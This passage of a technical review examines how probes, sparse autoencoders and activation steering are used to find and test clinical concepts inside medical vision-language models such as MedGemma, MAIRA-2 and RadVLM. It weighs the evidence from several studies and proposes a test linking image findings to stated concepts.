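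Replacing the images with blank ones could show whether the aids help Qwen3-VL-8B use the image or give it the answer in text. If the model still answered about 84% of the questions correctly with the aids and a grey image, its accuracy would come from the added text. If removing the image lowered accuracy much more with the aids than without them, the aids would be helping the model use the image. Boxes are the more promising aid because coordinates contain less of the answer than a description does, although a box around a lesion still reveals that there is something to find.

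In a clinic, something would also have to supply the boxes. LVLMs did poorly when Xiong and colleagues asked them to locate their own evidence, which suggests that they can't supply the boxes themselves. Training can improve localization. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedGround*, fine-tuned models on 25,420 descriptions of image regions paired with boxes. MedGemma-4B's localization score rose from 50.4 to 71.2 on dermoscopic images and from 3.5 to 33.1 on MosMedPlus, a set of lung CT scans. A separate model trained this way could supply boxes to a frozen LVLM, but drawing a box around a whole mole is much easier than locating a veil within it.

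## Looking for the concepts inside the model

A model with a single internal signal for "dark, disordered lesion" can pass the same input-output tests as a model with separate signals for a veil and irregular streaks. Suppose the first model writes "veil" when its signal is above 0.7 and "streaks" when it is above 0.5. For a lesion with a signal of 0.9, both models list both findings. If a tester paints over the veil and the single signal falls to 0.6, both models drop the veil and keep the streaks. Painting over the streaks instead would expose the difference, because the single-signal model would again drop the veil. But the tester has to think of that edit, and no finite set of edits can distinguish all possible internal arrangements.

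To find out which arrangement a model has, a tester must examine its activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the reply. After each layer, an LVLM holds a vector h for every token, with 2,560 entries in MedGemma-4B. A concept rarely has an entry to itself. Models seem to store more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of entries. The tools for finding concepts therefore look for directions. These tools need access to the activations, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

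### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from the activations. To build one for pleural effusion, a developer runs labelled X-rays through the frozen model, stores h from one layer for each image, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for X-rays with an effusion and close to 0 for the others. The developer then tests the probe on new images. A more complex probe may not help much. In *MedProb* (2026), replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed average accuracy on three sets of medical image questions from 81.4% to 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 81.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

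A probe learns whatever separates the labelled images. In the invented hospital, a probe for melanoma could succeed by detecting the purple ink. Probes can also do better than chance on an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) includes an image encoder with random weights as a control, and classifiers that used its output to recognise anatomy had an AUC of 0.606 to 0.651. A developer should therefore run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. A probe that clearly beats this control shows that the model contains the information, but the model may still not use it.

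A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels, by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use this standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder (top line) turns h into a list z of feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to rebuild h. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms to minimise the loss L, which combines the error in the rebuilt vector with the sum of the activations, weighted by λ.

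Suppose λ is 0.1 and the SAE can rebuild a vector in two ways. It can use two features with activations of 3 and 1, leaving a squared error of 0.2, or eight features with activations of 1 each, leaving no error. The loss is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 with two features and 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 with eight, so training favours using two. Some newer SAEs drop the λ term and keep only the largest activations.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. The tester adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs,

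h′ = h + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the feature. To remove feature j completely, the tester subtracts its current contribution, zⱼdⱼ. If d stands for an effusion, adding it should make the model report one. The control is to do the same with an unrelated feature of similar size, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

The medical model stays frozen, but the probe or SAE has its own weights that must be trained, so the term "training-free" applies only to the diagnosis, not to this check. A probe also needs every training image to be labeled for every concept, and prompting was meant to avoid that labeling.

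Training an SAE requires no concept labels and can take little compute. For *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for ten layers of one model on 3,000 cases in under one GPU-hour. Working out which features to steer took about 20 more GPU-hours. A developer who switches to a new model has to repeat both steps.

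### Features in contrastive models and image encoders

Renzulli and colleagues trained their SAE on the image vectors of MedCLIP, a contrastive model for chest X-rays. The SAE represents each 512-entry vector using a dictionary of 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active for a typical image. The rebuilt vectors keep 98% of the variance of the original vectors.

A feature is a direction, so it needs a description before people can interpret it. Renzulli and colleagues showed MedGemma the X-rays that activated a feature most strongly and asked what they had in common. They then gave MedGemma this description and a new set of X-rays, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones matched. Guessing would score 50%. The SAE had 21 distinct descriptions that scored above 70%, including right-sided pleural effusion and severe cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), while the original MedCLIP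 entries had two. The scores fell when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the features, so the descriptions were not arbitrary.

The comparison of 21 with two overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP has entries, which gives it many more chances of a high score. The advantage was smaller when the researchers measured how widely each feature's or entry's correlations were spread over the dataset's 14 labels. The average entropy was 2.25 bits for the SAE's features and 2.38 for the original entries, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 labels. Many of the feature names also combine findings, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly". A concept-based explanation would list these findings separately, so the feature matches neither one exactly.

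*MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) uses abdominal CT scans and a frozen 3D model, Merlin. It names each SAE feature after the medical term whose text vector is closest to the feature's direction. Every feature gets a name, however poor the match, and the names depend on the same kind of similarity score that CLIP gave to concepts that were not visible.

MedGemma then compared the 25 most active concepts for each scan with the radiologist's report. On one dataset, the report supported a median of about 30% to 35% of them. On the other, it supported fewer than 10%, and MedGemma classed more than 80% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the unsupported concepts may have been correct, because reports leave out many normal and minor findings. The supported concepts may also include terms that fit almost any abdominal scan. Haque and colleagues give no score for randomly chosen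 terms, which would show how often this happens.

Wesp and colleagues studied two image encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Classifiers that used only ten SAE features to recognise anatomy had AUCs of about 0.80 for BiomedParse and 0.75 for DINOv3, down from the original 0.907 and 0.912. The classifiers therefore kept 87.8% and 82.4% of the original AUCs, but guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would keep about 55%. Measured from chance, they kept roughly 73% and 61% of the performance. The dataset excludes diseased patients, so the result applies to recognising organs, not findings such as an effusion.

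| SAE | Who named the features | Who checked the names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues, MedCLIP | MedGemma, from the most activating X-rays | MedGemma, on a balanced set of X-rays | 21 distinct names above 70% |
| Haque and colleagues, Merlin | Closest term in a medical vocabulary | MedGemma, against the radiologist's report | Median of 30–35% supported, or below 10% |
| Wesp and colleagues, BiomedParse and DINOv3 | MedGemma 27B, from five images and their metadata | MedGemma 27B, choosing between five names | Correct for 70 and 83 of 100 features |

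No clinician checked the names in any of these studies. Wesp and colleagues tested only the 100 features per encoder that responded most consistently to particular organs. Their judge also saw the same five images the name was based on, so a correct choice does not show that the name would predict which new images activate the feature.

MedGemma may also be unreliable on some findings. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) found that MedGemma-4B detected only 38% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs with air around them) and reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays labelled as not having it. The name of one of the 21 MedCLIP features includes "severe right-sided pneumothorax". A radiologist should look at the images behind such a feature before anyone relies on its name.

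Even when the names of its features are uncertain, an SAE can help find influences that nobody thought to test, which planted cues would miss. Renzulli and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE features revealed biases in melanoma classifiers' data. In the invented hospital, a dermatologist who looked through the images that most activated one feature might notice that they all contained purple ink.

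### Features named from text

MedCLIP and the image encoders don't generate text, so their features can't be compared with stated findings. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, an LVLM that generates chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o named the features, and a language model then used each name to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, no better than guessing. Among the 61 best features, the researchers noticed seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis.

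The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could read X-rays. The SAE also received little image data, because they kept only the last token of each X-ray. At most three of the roughly 220 tokens per case came from images, and the rest were text, including the radiologist's findings. A feature named "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" may therefore respond to the word "atelectasis" rather than to collapsed lung tissue in the image.

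Bouzid and colleagues then steered MAIRA-2 by adding or subtracting a feature's direction at every token. A language model scored how much the report changed, both as intended and in other ways. They chose features with clear names but report mixed success that varied by feature. So a feature's name can predict when the feature is active even if steering with that feature fails to control what the model writes about the subject.

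### A feature that changes MedGemma's answers

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked inside MedGemma-4B for the cause of its inconsistent answers. They collected 158 cases in which rewording a question about a chest X-ray switched the model's answer between "yes" and "no". For each case, they passed the activations at layer 17 of 34 through an SAE and compared the features for the two wordings. Feature 3818 often changed the most.

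To find out what it responds to, they varied the wording for a single image.

| Question | Activation of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature tracks how formal the question is, and that MedGemma answers "no" more readily when the feature is active. The feature does not simply detect the word "evidence", which appears in both a high-scoring and a low-scoring question. Some of the questions also name different findings, but the feature affected the answer similarly for enlarged hearts, effusions and other findings, which supports their interpretation.

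They tested the feature's effect by removing only the part of it that the new wording had added:

h_patched = h_reworded − (z_reworded − z_original)d,

where z is the activation of feature 3818 for each wording. They measured the margin, the model's preference for "yes" over "no". On average, the patch undid 44.8% of the change in the margin (95% interval 40.1% to 49.5%), but it restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases. For example, if rewording moves the margin from +2 to −1, undoing 45% of the change brings it to +0.35 and restores "yes". If rewording moves it from +1 to −2, the same repair stops at −0.65, and the answer stays "no". In 158 other cases where the answer had not switched, the patch barely moved the margin.

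A simpler repair is to set the feature to zero for every question. The table gives percentages. A question counts as flipped if any rewording changes its answer.

| Change | Questions flipped | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image | New answer with another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| Control feature set to zero | 15.4 | 78.1 | 66.3 | 30.9 |
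| Fixed wording for all questions | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 | 30.2 |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and fixed wording | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 33.1 |

The last two columns are useful because a model that ignores the image may also give very consistent answers. Setting the feature to zero made MedGemma more consistent and slightly more dependent on the image, and the control feature had almost no effect. On a second dataset, PadChest, the share of flipped questions fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. These results are good evidence that the feature influences the answers.

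The repair lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure whether it produced more false positives or more missed findings. More false positives seem likely, because MedGemma is more likely to answer "yes" when the feature is inactive. Putting every question into one fixed form reduced flips about two thirds as much as the repair did, with less than half the accuracy loss, and it requires no SAE.

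The test of these repairs apparently used 4,407 questions, although only 3,266 from this dataset remained after a language model removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Some of the flips may therefore have been correct responses to a different question. On the rewordings that remained, MedGemma-4B changed its answer 6.7% of the time. That is a percentage of rewordings rather than questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15.6%, but the problem is probably smaller on the filtered set.

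*PSF-Med* also describes MedGemma-4B as a version of Gemma 2, but Kale and Bajwa describe it as Gemma 3 with a medical image encoder. Gemma 3 is almost certainly right, because Gemma 2 came only in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The confusion may come from the SAE's name, gemma-scope-2-4b-it, in which the "2" refers to the second Gemma Scope collection of SAEs.

Google trained this SAE on the general-purpose Gemma model, not on MedGemma, and that matters more than the version number. The SAE's dictionary may therefore lack directions that MedGemma learned in medical training, such as one for blunting of the angle at the base of the lung. A dictionary from a general language model would likely contain a feature for formal wording. The study shows that wording influences MedGemma's answers through this feature, but it can't show which clinical concepts MedGemma has.

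### Steering models that write reports

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training SAEs on the activations of each model they steered (RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne). They shortlisted about 500 features per layer that were more active in either the worst or the best reports, then set each one to zero in 100 validation cases and counted the errors. They listed features to suppress if errors fell and to boost if errors rose.

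When the model writes a new report, the method sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones, which turns z into z′. It then changes the activations by

h′ = h + α[decode(z′) − decode(z)],

where decode is the SAE's decoder. Because the formula uses the difference between two decoded vectors, the SAE's own reconstruction error cancels out. The researchers applied this at four layers and chose α between 0.2 and 0.5, since larger values made the reports incoherent.

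The main measure was GREEN, which uses a language model to compare the generated report with a radiologist's. The score is M / (M + E), where M is the number of matching findings and E is the number of significant errors. Steering raised the average score from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne.

RadVLM's higher score came with more errors in total.

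| Error in RadVLM's 3,314 test reports | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons with earlier scans | 15,379 | 16,014 |

GREEN can rise in this situation because recovering a missing finding raises the score more than inventing one lowers it. Suppose a report has two matching findings and four errors, for a score of 2/6, or 33%. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has three matches and five errors, and its score rises to 3/8, or 38%.

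Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the extra false findings mainly to fuller reports with some repeated stock phrases. But in one of their examples, the unsteered report correctly described a catheter and an otherwise normal X-ray, and steering added a pleural effusion and atelectasis that were not there. In a concept-based explanation, both would be invented concepts. On a second dataset, IU-Xray, steering reduced the number of missed findings by 850 and added 223 false ones, so total errors fell. The balance between benefit and harm depends on the hospital's images and reports.

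The researchers identified features by their effect on errors, not by clinical meaning, but they also looked at the text that most strongly activated some of them. Several features seem to control writing habits. One is active mostly near the end of a report, in lists such as "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia." Another is most active on mentions of old rib fractures and an implanted nerve stimulator, so the researchers labeled it "incidental findings". But that feature is active in all 9,951 reports they examined, so the label describes only its strongest activations.

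Feature 2541 shows most clearly that a feature's name is not enough to predict its effect. It is most active where the report mentions an effusion together with atelectasis, but removing it made RadVLM miss 0.09 fewer findings per report and add 0.14 more false ones. The text alone might suggest that removing it would make the model miss more findings. The researchers trust the measured effect over the text, as should anyone who names features from examples.

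The features to boost affected similar kinds of error in all three models, but the features to suppress overlapped less, so a developer who wants to reduce invented findings in a new model can't copy the list of features from another model.

### Readable, causal and stated concepts

These studies support different claims about a concept inside a model, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

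| Claim about an effusion | Test | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is readable | A probe or feature identifies effusions in new X-rays | The model may not use this information |
| It is causal | Removing its direction changes the answer, and removing a control direction does not | The direction may represent something else, such as the word "effusion" |
| It is the concept the model states | The same direction responds to fluid in the image and makes the model report an effusion | The diagnosis may still not depend on the stated effusion |

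Only a direction that passes the last test would show that the word "effusion" in an explanation corresponds to an internal state that detects effusions. No published study seems to have shown this for a finding in medical images. The studies of MedCLIP and the image encoders connect features to images, but those models don't write text. Bouzid and colleagues and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did change the text of report-writing models, but the former named their features from text and the latter selected theirs by errors. Feature 3818 is causal, but it is not a clinical concept.

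Kale and Bajwa come closest, because they compare a model's answer about one finding with what a probe can read from the same model. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B whether each of 864 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Half were labelled positive, but both models answered "no" every time. The explanations were fluent. For one collapsed lung, Qwen2.5-VL wrote that a pneumothorax would appear as a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, and that the image showed no such space. On the positive images, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of only 2.6% relative to "no".

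A linear probe nevertheless found some information about pneumothorax in both models' activations. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding but suppress it in the output, and that a weak representation is also part of the problem. If so, the concept a model states ("no pneumothorax") contradicts the one a probe can read from its activations.

The evidence for suppression is thin, however. Qwen2.5-VL's probe had an AUC of 0.634 at its best layer and 0.578 when cross-validation chose the layer, which is not far above chance. The probe may also have detected chest drains rather than collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these drains to treat a pneumothorax, and many of the positive X-rays show one. Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in 52.7% of a sample of 150 positives. A probe trained on these X-rays could use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. The case for suppression would be much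 stronger if a steering test showed that adding the probe's direction made Qwen2.5-VL answer "yes" to the question about pneumothorax but not to questions about other findings.

A developer could test whether a stated concept matches an internal one by combining methods that already exist. For effusions, the steps would be:

1. Find a direction for effusion in an open LVLM, using X-rays labelled by radiologists and excluding those with chest drains.
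2. Edit the effusion out of some new X-rays and check that the activation along this direction falls. It should not fall when the editor removes a different finding.
3. Restore the original X-rays, subtract the direction from the model's activations and ask about each finding separately. The answer for effusion should change to "absent", while the answers for an enlarged heart and other findings stay the same.
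4. Add the direction for X-rays without an effusion and check that the model now reports one.
5. Repeat the steering with a control direction of the same size, and with formal and casual questions.

If the direction passes the image test but fails the steering tests, the model detects effusions, but its statements about them don't depend on that direction. If it passes only the steering tests, the direction probably controls the model's use of the word "effusion" rather than its detection of fluid.

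In a system like CBVLM, this would check the step that turns the image into concepts. Chest X-rays are the obvious place to start because RadEdit can already edit single findings.
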